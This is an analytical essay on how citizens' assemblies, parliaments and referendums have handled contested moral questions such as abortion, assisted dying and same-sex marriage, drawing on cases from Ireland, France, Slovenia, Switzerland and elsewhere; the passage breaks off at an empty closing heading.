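On abortion, politicians and journalists had misread the public. One reporter wrote that the Assembly's results were more liberal than most people would have imagined likely, although polls had pointed towards liberalisation for some time. Polls could show that most people wanted a less strict law, but not which law they would accept after hearing the objections to it. The Assembly's ballots gave at least a first answer to that question. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* notes that the members produced a detailed framework for legislation.

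Parliament could have done that drafting itself, but perhaps not as thoughtfully. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (Suiter, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) compares the Assembly with the committee, which discussed the same subject within about a year of each other. It analyses their plenary sessions for cognitive complexity, a psychological term for how far a speaker recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. By this measure, the Assembly's members showed a deeper grasp of the subject. Both experts and politicians adjusted how they spoke to suit the committee's more combative setting, so part of the difference probably comes from the forum rather than the people. Complex speech isn't necessarily correct, and a politician who states a firm position in plain words may be doing the job voters elected them to do.

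### Can an assembly inform people who weren't there?

Ireland voted in October 2018 on removing the offence of blasphemy from its constitution, five years after the Convention recommended it. In the two weeks before the vote, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up Deliberation*, tested whether a short summary of the Convention's work would help voters. They cut the Convention's 39-page report to one page, in the style of the statements American voters get from a Citizens' Initiative Review. Thirteen former Convention members checked the page and agreed it was fair.

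The researchers randomly divided 776 people into four groups. One read nothing about the Convention, one read its key findings, one read arguments for and against the change, and one read both the findings and the arguments. Everyone then answered six factual questions.

People who read the key findings did better than the first group on three of the six questions. Adding the arguments didn't help, and on four questions the group that read both knew less than people who read only the findings. But the group that read both reported more compassion and sympathy when they considered how blasphemy might affect people whose lives were very different from their own.

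The researchers interpret this last result as empathy for the other side, but the question didn't mention the other side, and a respondent could have been thinking of a religious minority or a comedian facing prosecution. The gains in knowledge were modest, and people took the test soon after reading the page. A real voter would have to find the page, read it and remember it until polling day.

The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone changed their vote. Suiter and colleagues cite a review of similar American experiments in which telling voters how a panel had voted did not by itself predict any change in their judgements, and the content of the statement mattered more.

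An assembly can help people vote in line with their values without changing the overall result much. Suiter and Reidy (2019), in *Does Deliberation Help Deliver Informed Electorates*, examined how well people's votes matched their values in three Irish referendums. The match was closer when a deliberative phase had come first, and it improved as such phases became more established. If an assembly makes a proposal clearer, conservatives who might have voted yes by mistake vote no, and liberals who might have voted no by mistake vote yes, so the total may hardly change. But three referendums are a very small sample. Most Irish adults had also been hearing arguments about abortion for decades, and might have known which vote matched their values without the help of a 99-member assembly.

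### The defeats of March 2024

An assembly's backing is not enough to carry a referendum. In 2024 the government lost two that followed a citizens' assembly on gender equality and seemed to take the same route as earlier successful ones, through a parliamentary committee to the ballot.

The family amendment would have extended the constitution's idea of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships". The care amendment would have replaced a 1937 clause about women's life in the home with one about care within families. The governing parties and most of the opposition, including Sinn Féin, backed both (The Irish Times, 2024). On a turnout of 44.4%, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment, according to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*.

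Early polls favoured the government's two amendments in 2024, but support collapsed within weeks. GCN, an Irish LGBTQ+ publication, reported a poll in which 52% supported the family amendment and 15% opposed it, while 59% supported the care amendment and 12% opposed it. In the same poll, 53% said they knew hardly anything about the referendums. Support held up much better in the abortion referendum, where the yes side averaged about 70% of declared voters in one company's 2018 polls and finished at 66%.

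Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) asked 3,557 people why they voted as they did. The table lists the main reasons common to both referendums.

| Reason for voting no | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy with the wording, or found it vague | 27% | 12% |
| Lack of information or clarity | 16% | 25% |
| No need for change | 17% | 16% |
| Distrust of the government, or a protest vote | 7% | 6% |
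| To protect the role of mothers or women | 6% | 6% |

These figures are uncertain because the sample included too few no voters. Only 57% had voted no in the family referendum, about eleven points below the actual result, probably because no voters were more likely to refuse an interview. People who distrust the government may also distrust interviewers, so the figure in the fourth row could well be too low.

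The assembly wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community, but the government's text covered only care within families and said that the state would "strive" to support it. CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage affected communities* criticises the government for departing from what both the assembly and the committee had proposed. According to eolas Magazine, Sinn Féin's leader, Mary Lou McDonald, accused the government of a "solo run" and promised to hold the votes again with the assembly's wording, although her party had supported the changes.

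A stronger text would have won some people over, but probably too few to pass the care amendment. Among those who voted no on care, 8% worried that the state would have less responsibility, 7% about the effect on carers and the people they look after, and 5% about disabled people's rights. Even if these were all different people and all of them would have voted yes to the assembly's version, the amendment would have got only about 41%. Voters also approved amendments in 2015, when the government had changed the wording, and in 2018, when parliament had cut back the Assembly's proposals on abortion.

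In 2018 voters could read the abortion law that the government meant to pass. In 2024 nobody had drafted a law to say which relationships were "durable", or what would follow for tax, inheritance, welfare and immigration. Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, concludes in its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) that this left voters uncertain about what the family amendment would do. In a survey it cites, 38% of no voters said that "durable" relationships were poorly defined. This is a good explanation of the family vote, but it works less well for the care amendment, which lost by more even though the commission thought it was easier to interpret.

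The government approved the proposals on 7 December 2023, and parliament passed them on 24 January, just over six weeks before the vote. The commission now recommends publishing an amendment at least sixteen weeks before a vote. After the abortion Assembly voted, people had thirteen months to debate its recommendations. The gender equality assembly had also met during the pandemic, when few journalists were paying attention. On polling day, 47% of voters in the Ipsos B&A survey knew it had taken place, and 39% weren't sure.

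Only 31% of no voters rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 45% of yes voters on family and 49% on care. Some of the no voters who gave lower ratings presumably voted no because they didn't understand the proposals. Others may have read the text carefully and rated their understanding low because they found it vague.

Reidy and Suiter, in *Devil in the detail*, blame a combination of all three causes. They add that people who knew about the assembly were again more likely to vote yes, but there were too few of them to change the result. The link between knowing about an assembly and voting for its proposals therefore appeared even when the country voted firmly no. This could be because assemblies persuade the few people who notice them, or equally because those people tend to vote yes anyway.

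The 2024 votes also had lower stakes. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) points out that in 2015 and 2018 the constitution blocked specific reforms, whereas the 2024 amendments were more abstract statements of values. A no vote in 2018 would have kept the ban on most abortions. In 2024, parliament could already support carers by ordinary law, and it had given unmarried couples some legal rights in 2010. Someone who liked the general idea but couldn't tell what the new wording would do had little to lose by voting no.

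## What happens when an assembly advises and parliament decides?

France legalised assisted dying in August 2026 without a referendum. A citizens' convention had recommended it in 2023 by about three to one, but the lower house of parliament passed the law by only 291 votes to 241, after the upper house had rejected it three times.

Under the previous law, from 2016, a doctor could sedate a patient continuously until death if the patient had an incurable illness, was close to dying, and was suffering in a way that treatment couldn't relieve. In September 2022 the national ethics committee concluded that France could ethically legalise active help to die, but that it would be wrong to change the law without also acting on palliative care. President Emmanuel Macron called for a citizens' convention the same day.

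### The convention and its minority

The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, ran the convention and published its report. Recruiters called randomly generated phone numbers, 85% of them mobiles, and filled quotas for sex, age, region, type of town, education and occupation. The 184 members were aged 20 to 87. They met for 27 days over four months, and none dropped out. Ireland's Assembly met for five weekends on abortion.

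The prime minister asked the members whether the existing framework suited the situations dying people faced or needed to change. The question didn't mention assisted dying, so members could have answered that better palliative care was enough. They heard from 60 to 70 people, including leaders of five religious denominations, carers, and speakers from countries that already allowed assisted dying. Campaigners for and against assisted dying debated in front of the members, and fact-checkers were available to answer questions.

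Halfway through, members formed eight groups according to their opinions. The groups ranged from people who wanted only to apply the 2016 law properly to people who wanted help to die to be available to anyone who chose it, whatever their health. According to Vie publique's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023), 167 members were present for the vote in February 2023, and almost 75% of them supported active help to die. The convention's final report puts the figure at 75.6% of those voting, with 23% against.

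The report gave opponents slightly more space than the majority to explain their views. Opponents argued that few patients or doctors knew the 2016 law well, and that 21 of France's departments had no palliative care unit, so France should first provide the care it had already promised. They feared that frail or disabled people would feel they were a burden and ask to die, and that carers would leave the profession. They also expected any conditions to loosen over time, because each one would seem unfair to the patients it excluded. The report also explains why some members came round to these views during the convention.

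This may be why so few members rejected the result. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert* reports that 92% approved the final report. If roughly the same people voted on assisted dying and on the report, most opponents of assisted dying must have approved a report that recommended it.

### Three years in parliament

When the convention finished in April 2023, Macron promised a bill by the end of that summer and a ten-year plan for palliative care, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir sous conditions*. The president of the lower house, Yaël Braun-Pivet, told members their statements were "our compass". Neither promised to adopt the convention's proposals. In a hearing that the Assemblée nationale published, members told deputies that parliament would have to decide whether to put their proposals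 on care into law.

The government introduced its bill only in 2024, and it lapsed when Macron dissolved the lower house that June. Deputies revived it the following year as a bill of their own and dealt with palliative care in a separate one. The Senate, whose members local officials elect, kept rejecting assisted dying, and a joint committee of the two houses failed to find a compromise. The French constitution lets the lower house have the last word on ordinary laws. The lower house used that power to pass the law on 15 July 2026, with 29 abstentions, as Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports. The law would have failed if 26 deputies had changed sides.

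The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, approved it on 14 August with three reservations. Macron signed it four days later.

### What the members asked for and what they got

The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026), allows assisted dying for adults who are French or legally settled in France. They must have a serious and incurable illness that threatens their life and has reached an advanced or terminal phase. They must also have suffering that treatment can't relieve, or that they find unbearable after choosing to refuse or stop treatment. Psychological suffering alone doesn't qualify. The doctor has fifteen days to answer a request, and the patient must then wait at least two days before confirming it.

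The table compares the law with the convention's detailed votes. Members usually voted twice on each proposal, once as it applied to assisted suicide (patients take the lethal substance themselves) and once as it applied to euthanasia (someone else gives it to them). The table shows both results where they differ.

| Issue | Convention members | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the substance | 40% wanted patients to choose; 28% wanted assisted suicide, with euthanasia as an exception | The patient, or a doctor or nurse if the patient is physically unable to |
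| Patients who can no longer express a wish | 58% and 65% would accept a request through earlier written instructions or a trusted person | Excluded |
| Other treatments | 55% and 60% wanted help to die only after every option had failed | The patient may have refused treatment |
| Who approves a request | 66% and 68% wanted a panel from several professions to settle it | One doctor, after consulting such a panel |
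| Checks by a commission | 57% and 55% wanted them to begin with the first request | After the death |
| Carers who object | 78% and 76% wanted a right to refuse | They may refuse, but must name a willing colleague |

Parliament was stricter than the convention about who could qualify, but looser about the checks. Under the law, the commission reviews cases after the death. Only a third of the convention's members had supported this approach, which was meant to avoid red tape. A member who voted for assisted dying because of the convention's proposed safeguards might reasonably feel let down.

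Parliament chose to allow euthanasia as an exception. Only 28% of the assembly's members had put this option first, but it fairly reflected their views. Another 18% opposed any help to die and 10% wanted assisted suicide alone, so if the members were lined up from most restrictive to most permissive, the one in the middle would have wanted euthanasia as an exception.

The convention had agreed most widely on palliative care. It adopted 65 proposals for improving care, each with about two thirds of the vote or more, and 79% of members wanted patients to have an enforceable right to palliative care. *Lois sur la fin de vie* (Lombard, 2026) notes that both houses passed the separate palliative care law almost unanimously in May 2026.

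### The opponents and the judges

The Grand Orient de France, a Masonic organisation that supported the reform, replied to critics that the law obliges nobody to do anything (GODF, *Le Parlement adopte définitivement la loi relative à l'aide à mourir*, 2026). That is a good answer to a doctor who doesn't want to take part, but a weaker one to the convention's minority, who worried about patients asking to die because they felt they were a burden. The law requires the doctor or nurse to suspend the procedure if they find that someone is pressing the patient to go ahead. But a patient may feel like a burden without anybody having said so, in which case the rule would not apply.

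Opponents also feared that patients would choose death because they couldn't get palliative care. Lombard thinks they misunderstand how the two laws fit together, since a doctor who receives a request must offer palliative care and make sure that a patient who wants it can get it. Lombard describes the law correctly, but a doctor can't provide care that isn't available nearby. Lombard also points out that a 1999 law had already promised access to palliative care, and cites the national audit office's estimate that training every family doctor in it would take more than a century at the current rate.

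Even the prime minister had doubts. The day before the final vote, the government announced on info.gouv.fr that the prime minister would ask the Council to examine the short waiting period, the treatment of adults under legal guardianship, and the conscience clause. The president of the Senate and groups of deputies and senators also referred the law. AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), a summary by the legal department of Paris's public hospitals, lists their objections, which ranged from human dignity to the vagueness of the conditions. The Council rejected these but attached three reservations:

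- A doctor must take account of what a patient's legal guardian says.
- Nobody can force a pharmacist to prepare or supply the lethal substance.
- A private institution can refuse to allow assisted dying on its premises if it plainly conflicts with the institution's mission, provided that patients can get it elsewhere.

In *Aide à mourir* (2026), the French palliative care society (SFAP) regretted that the Council had dismissed its other complaints about what it considered serious flaws. The Catholic University of Lille also regretted the decision, but in *Fin de vie* (2026) it welcomed the reservation for private institutions, so some of the law's opponents did get something from the review.

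Other critics questioned whether the Council was fit to judge the case. One of its nine members withdrew, and it rejected requests to remove two more over positions they had taken earlier. Benzina (2026), in *La légitimité du Conseil constitutionnel à l'épreuve de l'aide à mourir*, argues that it defined impartiality too narrowly. Two other members had signed an article in 2018 against legalising assisted dying, while the Council's president had said that year that the constitution did not prevent it. But Benzina accepts that a stricter test could have stopped the Council from working, because it normally needs seven members to decide a case and removing both challenged members would have left six. Benzina also criticises the prime minister for asking judges to review choices that the government had largely supported in parliament, which could turn constitutional review into a political tool.

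### Would a referendum have been better?

Macron had suggested in 2025 that he might call a referendum if parliament deadlocked. Some right-wing members of parliament later tried to start one on a proposal to exclude actively causing death from the definition of care. Neither referendum took place.

Leaving the decision to parliament made the law easier to adjust. Deputies could separate palliative care from assisted dying, so people who opposed one could support the other. They could also amend the safeguards line by line, whereas voters could only have accepted or rejected a finished text. The Council's reservations also depended on parliament passing the law, because since 1962 the Council has refused to review laws that voters adopt directly. A pharmacist who objected to a law passed by referendum could not have counted on the Council to add an exemption.

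The drawback is that the people who lost have less reason to accept the law. Among deputies who took a side, 55% voted for it, compared with the 66% of Irish voters who backed repeal of the Eighth Amendment. Opponents can point out that one house of parliament never agreed and that the public never voted on it. RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) quotes Macron as calling the process "an exemplary democratic debate", but many of the 241 deputies who voted against the law would probably disagree. The law may also be less secure, because a different majority could repeal it by an ordinary vote. Lombard expects it to come into operation in 2027, when France also elects a new president.

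The convention's 76% and parliament's 55% came from votes on different questions, though, so the gap doesn't show that parliament was far out of step with the convention. Convention members voted on whether to allow active help to die in principle, while deputies voted on one particular law. A member who supported the principle could have voted against this law because it excluded unconscious patients, or because the checks came too late. A referendum might have reduced that uncertainty, but it could also have failed for reasons that had little to do with the principle, as Ireland's votes on family and care did.

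### How far should a government bind itself?

Macron had promised much more to an earlier assembly. In 2019 the government asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially just way. Macron said he would send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or to a referendum, or put them directly into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals in June 2020, and within days he rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways.

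Ministers and parliament then cut back many of the others. Members had wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law lowered the limit to two and a half. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Macron had also promised a referendum on putting climate protection into the constitution. That required both houses to agree on the same wording, which gave the Senate a veto it didn't have over assisted dying, and the houses failed to agree.

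Without a strong promise, a government can adopt only the proposals it already liked and use the assembly to justify them, and people may not want to give up 27 days for that. But a strong promise commits the government to proposals that may be expensive or conflict with one another, made by members whom voters can't remove. A president also can't promise how deputies will vote, so Macron's promise raised expectations that he didn't have the power to meet, and the members felt cheated.

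A government can more sensibly commit to a procedure. It could set a date for a bill, guarantee a parliamentary vote on the assembly's own version, and publicly explain each departure from that version. Such a commitment would have required French ministers to produce the assisted dying bill in 2023 and to explain why a commission should examine cases only after the patient had died.

Jersey, a self-governing island between England and France, came closer to this. In 2021 its government asked a citizens' jury of 23 islanders whether to permit assisted dying and, if so, in what circumstances. The jury met online, and 18 members supported permitting it for adults who were terminally ill or suffering unbearably. That November the island's parliament approved the principle by 36 votes to 10, exactly the same proportion as in the jury. A parliament can therefore match an assembly's majority without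 a referendum.

Jersey's parliament left the details for later. In May 2024 it voted 32 to 14 to go ahead with an assisted dying law for terminally ill people, and 27 to 19 against including those suffering unbearably from conditions that would not kill them. Because the votes were separate, islanders could see which part of the jury's advice their representatives had rejected, and who had voted against it.

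## What happens when a moral question goes to a vote without an assembly?

Slovenian voters backed assisted dying in June 2024 and blocked it in November 2025. No citizens' assembly studied the question before either vote. The 2024 vote was advisory, and 54.89% were in favour, according to the Državna volilna komisija's *Novinarska konferenca pred izvedbo glasovanja na zakonodajnem referendumu o Zakonu o pomoči* (2025), a press briefing from Slovenia's election commission. Parliament passed a law in July 2025. A citizens' initiative led by Aleš Primc, a right-wing politician, then forced a binding referendum on it, according to Reuters' *Majority of Slovenians voted against law on assisted dying* (2025). The opponents won with about 53.5%.

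The table compares these two votes with six others. The New Zealand percentages include spoiled ballots.

| Vote | Who wrote the proposal | Was there a finished text? | Binding? | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2009, banning minarets | Petitioners | Yes, a constitutional clause | Yes | 57.5% yes | The ban is still in the constitution |
| Australia 2017, same-sex marriage | Government | No | No | 61.6% yes | Parliament legislated within a month |
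| Taiwan 2018, keeping marriage in the Civil Code for a man and a woman | Petitioners | No | Yes, but it could not override the constitution | 72.5% yes | A separate law let same-sex couples marry in 2019 |
| New Zealand 2020, assisted dying | Parliament | Yes, an act | Yes | 65.1% yes | In force since November 2021 |
| New Zealand 2020, cannabis | Government | Yes, a draft bill | No | 50.7% no | The government dropped the bill |
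| Switzerland 2021, same-sex marriage | Parliament; opponents petitioned for the vote | Yes, an act | Yes | 64.1% yes | In force since July 2022 |
| Slovenia 2024, assisted dying | Parliament | No | No | 54.9% yes | Parliament passed a law in 2025 |
| Slovenia 2025, assisted dying | Parliament; opponents petitioned for the vote | Yes, an act | Yes | 53.5% no | The law never took effect |

### Voting on a principle and voting on a law

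In 2024 Slovenians voted on whether they wanted a law to "regulate the right to assistance in the voluntary end of life". This English wording comes from *Slovenia passes assisted suicide referendum in tight vote* (2024) by Schadenberg, who runs a campaign group against euthanasia. Each voter could imagine a different law, but in 2025 they voted on a specific one. According to JURIST's *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law in referendum* (2025), it would have let patients who were terminally ill or in severe pain take a lethal medicine with the permission of two doctors, and mental illness did not qualify. Someone who liked the idea but wanted stricter checks could have voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025 without changing their mind.

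New Zealand, by contrast, wrote the legislation before the vote. Parliament passed the End of Life Choice Act in 2019 on condition that voters approve it, and 65.1% did so at the 2020 election, according to the Electoral Commission's *Referendum Results*. They also voted on a cannabis bill that the government had published but not introduced. Re: News' *Euthanasia still a yes cannabis still a no and Labour keeps majority* lists what the bill would have allowed, down to the number of plants per household. The bill lost by 67,662 votes out of 2.9 million. A finished text didn't guarantee a yes, but it made clear what each result would mean. The New Zealand Government's *Government's response to preliminary referendums' results* confirmed that the act would take effect a year after the final count and that the cannabis bill would go no further that term.

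Australian voters had much less to guide them in 2017. The government had wanted an ordinary national vote on same-sex marriage, but the Senate refused to pass the necessary law. Ministers instead used a 1905 census act to have the national statistics office post a form to every voter. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Marriage Law Postal Survey, 2017* (2017), voters answered a single question: "should the law be changed to allow same-sex couples to marry?" Legally, the result was only a statistic, but the government had promised to let parliament vote on a bill if yes won, but not if no won.

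The Australian Bureau of Statistics announced that Yes had won with 61.6%, and the law passed about three weeks later, on 7 December. But nobody had asked voters whether a marriage celebrant or a wedding caterer with religious objections could refuse to serve a gay couple. Members of parliament fought over this while debating the bill, and governments tried and failed over the next several years to pass a separate law on religious discrimination.

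Uncertainty about what a law will do tends to help the no side, as it did in Ireland in 2024. Psychologists call a preference for the present arrangement, just because it is the present one, *status quo bias*. Voters don't need that bias to reject a change that would benefit most of them, though. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik gave a simple example in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose a reform would give 51 people in a town of 100 a gain of $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. Suppose also that 49 of the winners already know who they are. The remaining 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of those 51 therefore expects

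$$\frac{2 \times 5 - 49 \times 1}{51} \approx -0.76,$$

a loss of about 76 cents, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. Had somebody imposed it anyway, the two unexpected winners would have found out who they were, and a vote to repeal it would have failed by the same margin.

Assisted dying partly fits this pattern. A healthy voter can't know whether they will one day be a patient in agony whom the law helps or a frail patient who feels pressured to use it. The case differs somewhat from Fernandez and Rodrik's because many people object to assisted dying on principle, not because they have weighed their own chances. But the similarity suggests why undecided voters could reasonably reject a law they might come to value.

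Polls from both Slovenian votes fit the pattern. STA's *Majority in favour of assisted dying* (2024) reports that a survey days before the 2024 vote projected 64% support among decided voters, about nine points above the result. Before the 2025 vote, polls showed more than 54% in favour, according to the Slovenian American Times (2025), but fewer than 47% voted that way. In the Swiss minaret vote, by contrast, polls understated support for the ban. Swissinfo reported that they had predicted 53% would reject it, but 57.5% approved it. Some supporters may have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they favoured the ban. Voters who would never want to build a minaret also had little reason to be cautious, because the ban had no uncertain consequences for them.

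### Who writes the question

If voters can only accept or reject a proposal, whoever writes it can get more than most of them want. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much more in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Referenda, and the Status Quo* (1978). For example, assisted dying laws could be placed on a scale from 0, a total ban, to 10, help to die for any adult who asks. If the present law is at 0 and the middle voter wants a 4, that voter will still accept a 7, because 7 is three steps from 4 and 0 is four. A proposer who prefers 7 can therefore get it by making it the only alternative to the present law. If the present law were at 3, the same proposer could get no further than 5. The more unhappy voters are with the current law, the further a proposal can go beyond what they would have chosen and still be accepted.

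The model assumes that the proposer knows where the middle voter stands. Slovenia's governing parties evidently didn't in 2025.

They had also chosen the wording in 2024. In *Stališče Komisije Republike Slovenije za medicinsko etiko o referendumskem vprašanju o pomoči* (2024), the country's medical ethics commission called the question misleading and merely one of principle, and said that parliament's own legal service had also objected. Its main complaint was that the wording never mentioned doctors and nurses, who it believed would be obliged to end patients' lives under the bill then being discussed. Voters could only consent in advance to whatever law parliament chose to pass. The commission opposed the bill itself, so it was not neutral about the wording. Part of its complaint also became out of date, because the 2025 law required patients to take the medicine themselves. But it was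 right that a yes vote in 2024 gave parliament very little guidance on which law to write.

It proposed that supporters and opponents agree on the question's wording. That would probably make the question fairer, though either side could block a vote by refusing to agree.

Petitioners can slant a question as easily as governments can. In May 2017 Taiwan's constitutional court ruled that the Civil Code violated the constitution by excluding same-sex couples from marriage, and gave the legislature two years to fix this. Opponents of same-sex marriage collected signatures for a referendum in November 2018, and 72.5% of voters agreed that the Code should restrict marriage to a man and a woman. Supporters had proposed a rival question backing equal marriage under the Code, and 67.3% voted against it.

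The opponents had also written a milder question, presumably with something less than marriage in mind, on whether to protect same-sex couples' permanent life together by some means other than the Civil Code. It passed with 61.1%. The government, bound by both the court and the voters, left the Code unchanged and wrote a separate law that let same-sex couples register a marriage. The legislature passed this law in May 2019, and it at first gave these couples narrower rights to adopt. The law complied with the ruling and with the literal wording of the milder question, but many people who had voted with the opponents must have felt tricked.

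Swiss petitioners can force two kinds of vote. With 100,000 signatures, they can propose their own constitutional text, as they did on minarets. The whole text was "The construction of minarets is prohibited", and no one outside the campaign had to improve it before it went on the ballot. The government and most of parliament advised voters to reject it, but it passed, and the Federal Department of Justice and Police (2009) noted that it took effect at once. With 50,000 signatures, petitioners can demand a vote on an act that parliament has already passed. Opponents of same-sex marriage did this in 2021 and lost. Parliament had by then debated the act for years and settled such matters as lesbian couples' access to donated sperm, so the vote was on a text that people with opposing views had already argued over line by line.

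### Turnout

Fewer than half of eligible Slovenians voted in each referendum on assisted dying. Turnout was 41.43% in 2024 and, according to Euronews (2025), nearly 41% in 2025. About 22% of all eligible voters said yes in 2024, and about 22% said no in 2025. The apparent change of mind therefore involved only three or four in every hundred eligible voters. Some may have switched sides, while some supporters may have voted in 2024, when there was a European election on the same day, and stayed home in 2025. The totals don't show how many people did each.

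Countries often set a minimum, or quorum, to stop a small group from deciding for everyone, and its design can change the result. Since 2013, Slovenians have been able to reject a law only if a majority votes against it and those votes come to at least a fifth of the electorate. The national election commission (Državna volilna komisija) put the threshold at 339,205 votes in 2025, and opponents exceeded it by roughly 30,000. In 2012, 54.55% voted against a new family code that gave same-sex partners more rights, on a turnout of 30.31%. Those no votes came to about 16% of the electorate, so the code would have survived under today's rule.

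A Slovak referendum is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. This gives people who oppose a proposal a reason to stay at home, where they can't be told apart from people who don't care. In 2015, campaigners there held a referendum against same-sex marriage and adoption. Over 90% of those who voted agreed with them, but the referendum failed because only about 21% of the electorate turned out. TASR's *Summary* (2026) reports that another Slovak referendum failed in July 2026 with a turnout of 16.13%. The Slovenian rule seems better, because a no vote can only help the no side and a yes vote can't accidentally help defeat the law.

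High turnout makes a result harder to dismiss. New Zealand held its referendums on election day, and about 82% took part. The statistics office's *Australia supports changing the law to allow same-sex couples to marry* (2017) reports that 79.5% returned the form in Australia's voluntary postal survey. Yes won in every state and territory.

### Do the results last?

Some of these issues stayed settled after a binding vote, but often the vote settled less than it appeared to. In 2015, 63.51% of Slovenian voters rejected a law to open marriage to same-sex couples. In July 2022 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that excluding them from marriage was discrimination, and parliament changed the law that autumn, so the vote delayed same-sex marriage by about seven years.

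After losing Slovenia's 2025 referendum, supporters of assisted dying went to court, claiming that irregularities had affected the campaign. The election commission had confirmed the result by only four votes to two (*Zapisnik 19. seje Državne volilne komisije*, 2026). Under a test from the Constitutional Court (Ustavno sodišče), judges must annul a vote if irregularities affected the outcome or could have. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in March 2026, according to Schadenberg's *Slovenian Supreme Court upholds results of assisted suicide referendum* (2026). The Bridgehead's *VICTORY*, a celebratory account from an outlet that also opposes assisted dying, adds that the judges declined to rule on whether campaigners' claims were true. That is sensible, since judges who ruled on every campaign claim would end up running campaigns, but it leaves people who believe false claims decided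 a referendum with no remedy afterwards.

The result barred parliament from returning to the issue for twelve months. That year is now over, but the Slovenian Democratic Party, which opposed the law according to EWTN News (2025), has since come to power under Janez Janša. France 24's *Slovenia rejects a bill in a blow to PM Janez Janša's reform* (2026) reports that in October 2026 voters narrowly rejected one of his government's laws, on parliamentary inquiries, in another binding referendum.

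The minaret ban has proved much harder to undo. Swiss courts can't strike a clause out of the federal constitution, so only another national vote can remove it. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed two complaints in 2011 because the complainants had no plans to build a minaret, and it did not decide whether the ban was discriminatory.

Voters sometimes reverse themselves. In the US state of Maine, 53% voted to repeal a same-sex marriage law in 2009, and 53% voted to allow same-sex marriage in 2012.

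### Should a majority vote on a minority's rights?

Muslims made up about 5% of the Swiss population in 2009, and most of them weren't citizens, so they couldn't vote in the referendum on banning minarets. The people who voted for the ban gave up nothing themselves. This is the main objection to holding referendums on minority rights: a majority can restrict the rights of a minority too small to outvote it, without losing anything itself. Constitutional rights exist in large part to protect people in that position. The objection is weaker for assisted dying, because any voter may one day be the patient, although some disabled people argue that the pressure to die would fall mainly on them.

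Many Swiss municipalities used to let residents vote on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, in some places by secret ballot after reading a leaflet about each applicant. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied these leaflets and votes in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013). They found that the share of no votes was, on average, about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe.

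In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that rejected citizenship applicants were entitled to reasons, which a secret ballot cannot supply. Many municipalities then had to hand the decision to elected councils. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared how naturalisation changed in those that switched and those that didn't. The naturalisation rate rose by roughly 60% once councillors decided. Judges had forced the change, so the towns probably didn't switch because they had already become friendlier to immigrants. The increase was largest for the most marginalised groups and in places where voters were most hostile to foreigners.

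The same residents elected those councillors, who probably weren't much more tolerant than their neighbours. Hainmueller and Hangartner think the difference was that a councillor had to justify a rejection in writing and a court could overturn it, whereas a voter could reject a qualified applicant for any reason or none. Some of the increase may also have come from immigrants who had never applied before because they expected to lose.

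But a vote on whether one named person may become Swiss is quite different from a vote on a general law. A voter who rejects a Turkish family's application isn't making a rule that anyone else will have to live under. So the study is very strong evidence against letting the public decide individual applications, and weaker evidence against referendums on marriage.

Evidence on general laws is harder to interpret. In *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997), Barbara Gamble found that American voters had approved over three quarters of the ballot measures that restricted minorities' civil rights, whereas only about a third of all citizens' initiatives pass. But campaigners choose where and when to propose such measures, and they prefer places where they expect to win, so the high success rate partly reflects that choice.

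A campaign can also hurt people who go on to win. During Australia's 2017 postal survey on same-sex marriage, Stefano Verrelli and colleagues questioned about 1,300 lesbian, gay and bisexual people for *Minority stress, social support, and the mental health of lesbian, gay, and bisexual Australians during the Australian Marriage Law Postal Survey* (2019). Those who more often saw or heard messages against same-sex marriage reported more depression, anxiety and stress, but the link was weaker among people whose family and friends supported it. A single survey of volunteers can't establish that the messages caused the distress, because people who are already anxious may notice hostile advertisements more or remember them better.

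In *Structural stigma and the health and wellbeing of Australian LGB populations* (2018), Francisco Perales and Abram Todd matched a large household survey to the results in each electoral district. Gay, lesbian and bisexual people had worse health and lower life satisfaction where more of their neighbours voted no, and heterosexual people did not show the same gap. The health data came from before the vote, so the study does not prove that the campaign did damage, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It is better evidence that living among people who disapprove of you is bad for you, with or without a referendum.

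Neither study compares the campaign with a long fight in parliament, which would also have put hostile arguments on the news. But a referendum spreads the argument more widely, because campaigners have to persuade millions of people rather than a few hundred politicians, and a gay person's neighbours and colleagues help decide the question. Australia's parliament seems to have accepted that there was a risk, since during the campaign it passed a temporary law against vilifying or threatening people over their views on the survey, their sexuality or their religion.

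### The case for voting anyway

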